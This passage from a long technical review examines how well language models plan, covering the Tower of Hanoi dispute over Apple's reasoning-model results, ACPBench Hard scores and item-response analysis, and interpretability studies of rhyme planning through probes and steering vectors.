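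Much of this expense is avoidable if the model writes a heuristic for a search program instead of writing every plan itself. An online leaderboard for the same eight domains gives results for such heuristics, written as program code. The developers generate 25 candidates for each domain and keep the one that does best on training tasks. Pyperplan, a simple planner, can then use it on any number of tasks without calling the model again. With GPT-5's heuristics, Pyperplan solved 450 of 720 tasks (62.5%), compared with 57% when GPT-5 wrote the plans directly for Corrêa and colleagues' set. The two sets contain different tasks, so this small difference is weak evidence about which method solves more, but the search costs far less per task and doesn't produce invalid plans.

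Success on PDDL tasks also doesn't carry over to every other kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles about topological properties, such as whether one thing encloses another or how a knot is tied. It has reasoning tasks and planning tasks, and the average scores were:

| Model | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 19.8% |
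| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2% | 4.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best classical planners on PDDL tasks, solved hardly any of these planning puzzles. It also got most of the reasoning tasks wrong, so it may have misunderstood the puzzles before it started planning. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, did far better. On the easy level, it solved 81.9% of the planning tasks, while people solved 99.9%. It scored higher on planning than on reasoning at that level.

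The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. These tasks usually require planning, but they also require programming, knowledge and tool use, so a longer time horizon can't be attributed to better planning alone.

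## The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi results

In June 2025, a few months before language models matched the competition planners, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. They suggested that these models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied within days, and the dispute was mainly about whether the models had failed to find a solution or had known how to solve the puzzles but made mistakes while writing out the moves.

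### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour.
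- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a form of Blocksworld in which the blocks from two stacks have to end up interleaved in one.

Most of the tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Any valid solution counted, but one illegal move made the answer wrong.

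On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one printed example, Claude's thinking mode solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves, then went over the same solution several more times. The prompt may have been part of the cause, since some of the doubts in its output were about a garbled line describing the goal. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both types of model scored zero on the hardest ones.

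Reasoning models reached that point at roughly these sizes, though it varied from model to model:

| Puzzle | Size | Shortest solution at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 moves |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 crossings |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30 moves |

Reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzle grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero, even though most answers were far below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

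In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still fell to zero at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following an algorithm should take much less work than discovering one. But if the models had already learned this well-known algorithm and were making mistakes in carrying it out, including it in the prompt would not have helped.

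The researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping to show that the result did not depend on a famous algorithm, and again saw no improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search and the test did not measure whether it could follow a known solution.

### How small errors add up

The standard procedure for moving $n$ disks is to move the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

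$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Ten disks need 1,023 and 20 need 1,048,575, but none of these moves requires search, because the procedure determines them all.

Suppose a model knows the procedure and has a 1% chance of error on each move. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it completes the puzzle with probability $0.99^{2^n-1}$:

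| Disks | Moves | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would solve half of the six-disk puzzles and would probably fail all 25 attempts with nine disks, although it would follow the procedure equally reliably in both cases. This error rate is realistic, since the first mistake with ten disks typically came within about the first 100 moves.

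Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the length of task it completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At a 1% error rate per move, the model has an even chance of completing 69 moves without a mistake. To have the same chance with ten disks, which require at least 1,023 moves, it would need an error rate of about 0.07%. Each time the error rate halves, the model can solve a puzzle with about one more disk at the same odds.

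But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95% of the puzzles, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, and it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. It also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake tends to come.

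### Did the models run out of space?

The best-known reply came from Alex Lawsen, whom 9to5Mac (2025) identified as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) thanks the language model Claude Opus for most of the writing. The Decoder later reported that he called the paper a joke filled with errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited this when he dismissed the reply in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Marcus had earlier welcomed Apple's findings in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, written for Communications of the ACM. Some of Lawsen's objections can still be checked on their merits.

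Lawsen's first objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. The original version of his paper assumed that models list all the moves again at each step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this with large puzzles, and he corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need 2,550 tokens, 12 need 41,000 and 13 need 82,000. He accepted that the failures came well before the limit, but argued that models deliberately cut long answers short, and cited an output in which a model wrote that it was doing so.

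If a list of moves had only been cut short, the moves in it would be correct. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models usually made a wrong move early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. However, they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which also tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, reports that no answers were cut off when models had a 30,000-token budget.

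Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is further evidence against the view that output limits explain the failures, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because eight disks still take 255 moves in total and a mistake in any of the short answers ruins the solution.

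The same researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair struggled with as few as four disks, usually because it made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. That looks more like a failure to keep to a plan than an occasional mistake.

Output length may still help explain why the models wrote less reasoning. The prompt required a complete list of moves for every solution they considered, and each list takes about 10,000 tokens with ten disks. A model that goes straight to the final answer saves those tokens and has not necessarily given up. But this may be a bad choice if the model needs the extra text to keep track of the disks.

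Sampling (random choice of tokens) was not the main cause of the failures. When Shojaee and colleagues turned sampling off by setting the temperature to 0, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. Errors in execution could still be the cause, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

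### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross, but Apple's original tests included six or more, so models were bound to fail those puzzles. Lawsen wrote that models had received zero for correctly recognising impossible problems, but he gave no examples, and in an earlier test o1-preview had recognised only about a quarter of the impossible Blocksworld problems.

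Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that these puzzles need a larger boat, which changes the structure of the problem. In other words, the puzzles were unsolvable as originally set. They also replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 crossings. So the error affected part of the test, but not the finding that these models failed early.

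Claude evidently had trouble applying the rule about agents, and its failures on small puzzles had little to do with length. In a printed attempt with two pairs, it rejected several legal crossings, then broke the rule on its third crossing and declared the solution correct. The example in its prompt was a valid solution to the same puzzle.

A newer model did much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, or with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat.

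If the boat holds four people, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. If the boat holds three, two pairs don't fit, so some pairs have to split up, and the model has to find an order that keeps everyone safe. The solution for five pairs with the smaller boat is much shorter than the one for 100 pairs with the larger boat, but finding it requires more search.

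### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. The test was small, and he gives no exact scores.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model understands the problem. That is a fair objection to the claim that the models worked out the solution themselves. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle for three disks or 15.

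But the test does show that the models could state the procedure, whether or not they had memorised it. Apple also ran a test in which the prompt contained the algorithm. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that the models failed on eight disks because they didn't know what to do. Apple's test measured whether they could apply the procedure hundreds of times without a mistake, which a model doesn't have to do if it writes a program to carry out the steps.

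Lawsen's remaining objection concerned Blocks World. He quoted a prompt that required the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum" but still describes the minimum sequence as the puzzle's objective, so it is unclear which task the models were attempting.

### Mistakes in carrying out a known procedure

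Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. They then named words one after another, and the model had to add each word's number to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

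Its errors also became more frequent as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers, ordinary models made more new mistakes. Qwen3's thinking mode did not have this problem, so this effect may not explain why Apple's reasoning models failed. Reasoning greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Additions can be done in any order, though, so these figures don't translate directly into numbers of disk moves.

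Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested execution on the Tower of Hanoi itself. They always used ten disks but varied how many of the first moves the model had to list. The prompt gave a rule for which disk to move at each step, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy was high for short lists and fell as the lists got longer. Since the number of disks never changed, the size of the puzzle can't explain the drop.

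They propose that small errors build up as a model repeatedly looks back at similar tokens, and that it writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. In its simplest form (with two "directions" in which the model can go wrong), their formula for accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is almost 100% at 31 moves, 46% at 127 and 14% at 255. This matches the pattern in Apple's results, near-perfect scores followed by a steep fall, better than a constant error rate does. The full formula fitted most of their eight tasks, but a good fit doesn't prove that this is what happens inside the model.

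*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of an execution failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, listed the moves for seven disks correctly as far as move 22, then made an illegal move, followed by more invalid ones. At move 63, it wrote that all the disks had arrived, although seven disks need 127 moves.

If the main problem is execution, correcting mistakes as they happen should make much longer solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system divided the work into single moves in advance, discarded suspicious answers, and sampled more answers for each move until one was far enough ahead in a vote. Without such correction, even an error rate of one in a million would leave only a 35% chance of success. But because the work was already divided into single moves,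 the result is little evidence about whether a model can find a plan.

The Tower of Hanoi failures are therefore mainly evidence about executing long plans, and weak evidence that reasoning models can't find plans. They also don't show a fixed limit on length, since GPT-5 later wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift problem. River Crossing with four or five pairs better tests whether a model can find a plan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had difficulty with it even though it could list about 200 repetitive crossings. A verifier rejects a written plan whether the model failed to find a solution or made a mistake writing it out, so a low score on long problems doesn't by itself show which ability is missing.

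## Which parts of planning still fail

Researchers at IBM tested planning abilities separately to find out which ones models lack. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses yes/no and multiple-choice questions about actions and plans. A planner isn't given four actions to choose from, so the same group then wrote open-ended questions for *ACPBench Hard* (2025). It has ten questions for each of eight tasks in each of 13 domains, or 1,040 in all. Most of the domains are classical ones such as Blocksworld, Logistics and Ferry, in which a ferry carries one car at a time.

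### Eight kinds of question

The three-block problem can illustrate four of the tasks. Block C starts on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

- Which actions are possible now? There are two, unstacking C from A and picking up B. The model has to list both and nothing else.
- What changes if you unstack C from A? Your hand now holds C, and A becomes clear. Your hand is no longer empty, C is no longer clear, and C is no longer on A. An answer that misses any of these five changes scores zero.
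- Which fact can never become true? "A is on A" is a correct answer, and so is the same fact about B or C. Some sequence of moves leads to each of the other facts.
- Which fact does every plan have to pass through? Such facts are the landmarks that LAMA uses, and the answer can't be a fact from the start state or the goal. "A is clear" is one. The others are that C is on the table and that the hand holds A, B or C at some point.

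The fifth task is to name an action that can never become possible, such as stacking A on A. Stacking A on A requires the hand to hold A while A is clear. Each of those facts can become true, but never both at once, so it isn't enough to know which individual facts are reachable.

In the remaining tasks, the model has to find the first impossible step in a faulty plan, remove one or two unnecessary steps from a plan, or name an action that brings the goal one step closer. In the three-block problem, that action is unstacking C, while picking up B is possible but doesn't help.

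The scoring program sometimes has to run a planner to check whether a proposed fact is a landmark. The planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal without ever making that fact true, and if there is one, the answer is wrong.

### Scores on ACPBench Hard

Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, including these five:

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | o1-mini | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
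| List the possible actions | 25% | 21% | 38% | 44% | 0% |
| Give the effects of an action | 78% | 76% | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| Name an unreachable fact | 32% | 32% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| Name an unreachable action | 1% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 13% |
| Name a landmark | 29% | 12% | 38% | 56% | 49% |
| Find the first impossible step | 62% | 56% | 78% | 26% | 70% |
| Remove unnecessary steps | 54% | 65% | 44% | 46% | 5% |
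| Name a useful next action | 55% | 47% | 64% | 80% | 78% |

Several of the low scores probably have little to do with planning. o1-preview found the first impossible step in only 26% of the faulty plans, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one step. Counting those as correct would raise its score to about 90%. The expected answers number the steps from zero, which may explain some of these errors, although o1-preview's wrong answers were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

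The researchers also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. These limits are very low for reasoning models and may explain why GPT OSS 120B never produced a correct list of possible actions and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 5% of the time.

The list of possible actions has to be complete, which is hard when there are many. In ALFWorld, a household domain, the average question has 66 correct actions, and o1-preview got none of the lists exactly right. In Blocksworld, where the average is below five, it got all ten lists right. But o1-preview also scored zero in Grippers, which has about six actions per question, so length isn't the only obstacle.

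The poor results on unreachable actions are harder to dismiss. o1-preview answered 16 of the 130 questions correctly. In nine of those, it answered that no such action exists, and in another four, that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself.

Yet o1-preview named a useful next action 80% of the time. This task is the closest to planning itself, because a model that always answered correctly could build a shortest plan one action at a time. A model can evidently choose good steps without being able to identify the actions that will never be possible. If errors are independent, 80% accuracy per step would still produce an optimal six-step plan only about a quarter of the time ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$).

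### One ability or two

The uneven scores could mean that some tasks are simply harder, or that they need a different ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which, using *ACPBench Hard* and open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Each model was tested in up to three conditions: answering directly, writing a chain of thought first, and working as an agent that could record visited states and dead ends in files.

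The analysis uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The theory treats each right or wrong answer as evidence about two numbers that nobody can observe directly, the ability $\theta$ of the test taker and the difficulty $b$ of the question. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 88% if ability is two points above difficulty and falls to 12% if ability is two points below. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. Here, each combination of a model and a condition counts as one test taker, or respondent.

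In this one-skill version, a respondent with a higher $\theta$ has a better chance of answering each question correctly. A larger model that is better at stating the effects of actions should therefore also be better at finding landmarks.

The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two skills, each with its own ability and difficulty, and multiplies the two chances of success:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

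Neither factor can exceed 1, so the weaker skill sets a ceiling. Suppose both difficulties are zero and a model's second ability is stuck at −2. The last column shows what would happen if the two abilities were added together before applying $\sigma$, so that one could make up for the other:

| First ability | Second ability | Chance if multiplied | Chance if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6.0% | 12% |
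| 2 | −2 | 10.5% | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.7% | 88% |
| 6 | −2 | 11.9% | 98% |

However good the model becomes at the first skill, it can't get past 11.9% on this question.

Huang and colleagues fitted each version to part of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The one-skill version and the version that adds two skills each predicted 84.7% correctly. The version that multiplies two skills predicted 86.1%, a real but small improvement. Versions that multiply three or four skills did very slightly better, but they have many more parameters.

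The case for exactly two skills therefore depends on the penalty for extra parameters. Both criteria the paper uses, AIC and BIC, favour two multiplied skills. BIC adds a penalty of $\ln n$ for each parameter, where $n$ is the sample size. The published values correspond to $n = 9$, apparently the number of language models compared, but nine models in three conditions make 27 respondents. With $n = 27$, the one-skill version would have the better BIC.

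Twenty-seven respondents are also very few for estimating the 2,178 parameters of the two-skill version. Most of these parameters are question difficulties, and the program estimated two per question from only 27 right or wrong answers. The researchers limited the problem by pulling the estimates for questions of the same task towards each other, and say they used the method to compare versions, not to measure each question precisely.

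### What improves with size

The fitted difficulties divide most of the tasks into two groups. Giving the effects of an action, finding the first impossible step and listing the possible actions depend mainly on what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, the skill of judging single steps. Naming landmarks, unreachable facts and unreachable actions depends mainly on structural enumeration, the skill of surveying everything that can be reached from a state. Listing the possible actions requires a lot of both skills.

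The researchers then estimated how each ability changes with the logarithm of model size and with the way the model works:

| Change | Effect on judging single steps | Effect on surveying what is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with notes instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models were much better at the first skill but hardly any better at the second. Writing a chain of thought or keeping notes didn't help with the second either, although the notes were meant to.

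The flat line is compatible with larger models improving on the questions themselves. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B named an unreachable fact in 56.9% of cases, while the average over models was about 29%. Under the two-skill version, most such gains count as gains in the first skill, since every question needs some of both skills. The flat line therefore depends on that version being right, and it is based on few respondents.

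The hardest questions also give little evidence about whether the second skill improved. Almost every model failed almost all questions about unreachable actions, so their scores can't separate a weak model from a slightly better one.

### Supplying candidates or a complete list

Models did much better when they only had to judge answers. Huang and colleagues compared the open-ended questions with the yes/no and multiple-choice versions, and the average scores were roughly:

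| Task | Produce the answer | Choose from four options | Answer yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first impossible step | 45.5% | 49% | 71% |
| Give the effects of an action | 46.0% | 83% | 85% |
| Name an unreachable fact | 29.1% | 72% | 75% |
| Name a landmark | 24.5% | 77% | 77% |
| List the possible actions | 15.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Name an unreachable action | 2.9% | 66% | 63% |

The models scored 63% on yes/no questions about unreachable actions, only 13 points above guessing. The multiple-choice score of 66% is better evidence, because guessing among four options gives 25%. The models could often recognise an unreachable action but almost never came up with one.

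For some tasks, part of that gap also exists because the open-ended question requires more of the model. Listing every possible action is much more work than picking one from four options.

In one published failure, a model had to name an action in a Logistics problem that could never become possible. Unloading a package from an airplane at a location without an airport would have been a correct answer. The model named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had inferred which places were airports from the airplane's location instead of using the problem's list. Its notes included a reminder to check whether other locations could be airports, but it never checked.

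In another experiment, the researchers had a planner work out which facts or actions were reachable and put the result in the prompt. They also had the model write a program to do this survey. Qwen3.5-27B scored as follows:

| Task | Chain of thought | Complete list supplied | Own program | Learning from failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an unreachable fact | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
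| Name a landmark | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| Name an unreachable action | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

On unreachable facts, the complete list raised the score by 13 points. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, and a false list lowered the score by about 23 points, so the model was using the list's content. Gemma-4-12B improved more, from 46.9% to 66.2%. Qwen's own programs made the results worse, mostly because they described the problem wrongly or surveyed the wrong states. The final answer was correct whenever the program's survey was correct.

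Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read a list of what is reachable but can't produce one. The results for unreachable facts support this, but those for the other two tasks don't. A list of reachable facts may be little use for finding landmarks, because a fact can be reachable without being necessary. For unreachable actions, the model was given the list of reachable ones and had to name an action missing from it, but it still failed nine times out of ten.

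The last column counts against the stronger claim that the second skill responds only to where the survey is done. In that condition, the model analysed its failed attempts and tried again. It did better on landmarks than with the complete list, and the fitted value for the second skill also rose.

### What the probes found

A model that writes a wrong answer may still have information about the right one in its activations. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid. They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether each answer was valid. The probe was right in 66% of cases, while the models' own outputs were right in 50%.

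The probe was right and the output wrong in 32% of cases, and both were wrong in 18%. The other two shares follow from the accuracies:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The paper calls the 32% "externalization failures", meaning the model had the information but did not express it. The probe was most accurate on the effects of actions (88%), where the probe was right and the output wrong in 45% of cases. Its accuracy was 71% on unreachable facts and only about 58% on landmarks and unreachable actions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may largely lack the ability to do those tasks.

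But the 32% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the probe and the output were independent, the probe would be right and the output wrong in $0.66 \times 0.50 = 33\%$ of cases, close to the observed 32%. The figure follows from the two accuracies and doesn't identify a separate group of questions on which the model "knew" the answer. The probe's results also didn't predict which questions the supplied list would help with. With the list, the model correctly answered 14.3% of the questions that both the probe and the output had gotten wrong and 12.2% of those that only the output had gotten wrong, a difference that chance can easily explain.

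When a probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, it shows that a simple calculation can predict the answer from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers train the probe on correct labels, so it learns which patterns go with valid answers, while the model gets no such training. The probe may also have learned a shortcut. For example, a ferry can never sail from a place to the same place, so a probe could learn to mark as unreachable any action that names the same place twice, even if the model hadn't worked out which states are reachable.

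Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by comparing the probe with simpler predictors. Huang and colleagues did this for another probe, which predicted each question's fitted difficulties. That probe made smaller errors than predictors that used only the question's type or its surface features, such as the number of actions.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. It may be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Only changing the activations can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. The same limits apply to probes for words or actions the model hasn't written yet.

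### The strongest models remain untested

Huang and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, partly because of cost, and acknowledge that larger systems may have abilities that the models they tested lack. The newest closed model that Kokel and colleagues tested was o1-preview, so neither study shows how today's strongest models handle landmarks or unreachable actions.

Other tests suggest the difference could be large. On the topological puzzles in *MindTopo*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on planning, while no open-weight model tested through a hosted service exceeded 1%. Random legal moves score 0.53%.

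Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on the competition tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, and its long valid plans show that it is very good at judging single steps. This success doesn't establish that it can survey which states are reachable, because it could often follow a routine instead. It did poorly in Sokoban, which offers no such routine.

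## Implicit planning found inside language models

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of implicit planning, in which a model holds the plan in its activations instead of writing it down. The first line determines the sound at the end of the second, but the model has to write several words before it gets there. If it doesn't account for the rhyme until the last word, there may be no rhyming word that makes sense.

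### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, completes couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The Anthropic researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the model's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, which makes the features easier to interpret than the original activations.

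The researchers found active features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too. One line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to an animal. The researchers also inserted a representation of "green", and the model then wrote "green" even though it doesn't rhyme.

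This is evidence of both forward planning (an early representation causes a later word) and backward planning (the same representation shapes the words in between). But it comes from a few examples in one closed model, and Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Steering at a single token

Maar and colleagues used a method that needs much less compute on 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and used 85 of them to calculate steering vectors and the other 20 to test the vectors.

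Suppose the aim is to move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain". The researchers record the activations at one token near the end of each first line, average them within each family and subtract:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

Averaging mostly cancels out other differences between the lines. The factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. The method adds $v$ to the activations at that one token of a new line, and the model then writes the second line without further intervention.

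For example, after a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered, it tended to end the second line with "sun and rain".

Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering, except for a few that already rhymed poorly. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found their features, worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

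However, a changed rhyme is weak evidence of planning. A model with no plan could write most of the second line and only then use "brick" to pick a rhyme. If steering makes "brick" look like a word ending in "-ain", that model will also change its rhyme. To tell whether a model planned the rhyme, we have to check whether the words before it lead up to it.

### The regeneration test

To examine those words, Maar and colleagues took the second line a model had written for a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the couplet's first line and the second line's last word, then asked the same model to complete "And stood for years, enduring every".

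"Brick" is no longer in the model's context, so only the remaining words can favour an ending in "-ick". If the rhyme influenced the earlier words in the line, the original sound should come back more often than it would by chance, which is the rate expected if the rhyme affected only the end of the line.

The original rhyme came back more often than chance in every model. The researchers estimated chance from how often the regenerated words belonged to other rhyme families. They repeated the test with lines written under steering, and the new rhyme came back about as often as the original rhyme did in ordinary lines. Steering had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

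The poem's subject could explain some of this without any planning. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, where "light" is a likely last word. Steering partly controls for this, because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. But the steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound, since many words ending in "-ight" have to do with light. When steered towards "-ight" rhymes, Gemma2 9B continued a line about a bird with "bathed in a golden light".

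The plan in these models also seems less specific than the "rabbit" plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other, they could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They tested this on only one first line, but report that similar experiments gave the same impression. The models may mostly prepare for a sound and choose the word later.

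### Articles and verbs

Answers to questions allow a simpler test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. Maar and colleagues paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", wrote questions that suggest each noun, and calculated steering vectors in the same way. They added the vector near the end of the question, before the model started its answer.

In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant, such as "whale", made "a" more common and "an" less common. The nouns themselves were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced it much less often than a question written for it did.

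The vector might simply contain the article, because the answers to the two sets of questions differ in article as well as noun. The model would then write "a" because of the steering and choose a noun to match. A small experiment with Gemma3 27B tested a similar possibility for verbs. The question was how many keys are left after four of seven are lost, and the answer started with "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3".

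When the researchers steered the model towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt themselves, it never wrote "1". So the changed verb did not cause the changed number, and the steering vector must have affected the answer more directly.

That question was an unusually good case, since steering changed the number from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time across the test questions. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3. A model can apparently change its verb without changing the answer that follows, so a shift in the verb or article alone doesn't prove that the model planned its answer.

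### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme information forward. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two of them, in layers 30 and 31, seemed to read the steering vector.

To test these heads, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' activations with those from a steered run. They did this at a point in the second line where the steered and unsteered versions diverge. They then compared the model's scores (logits) for the first token of each continuation. A positive number in the table means that the model favours the steered one:

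| Last word without steering | Last word with steering | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trick | rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| vain | sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| sing | light | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| night | sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

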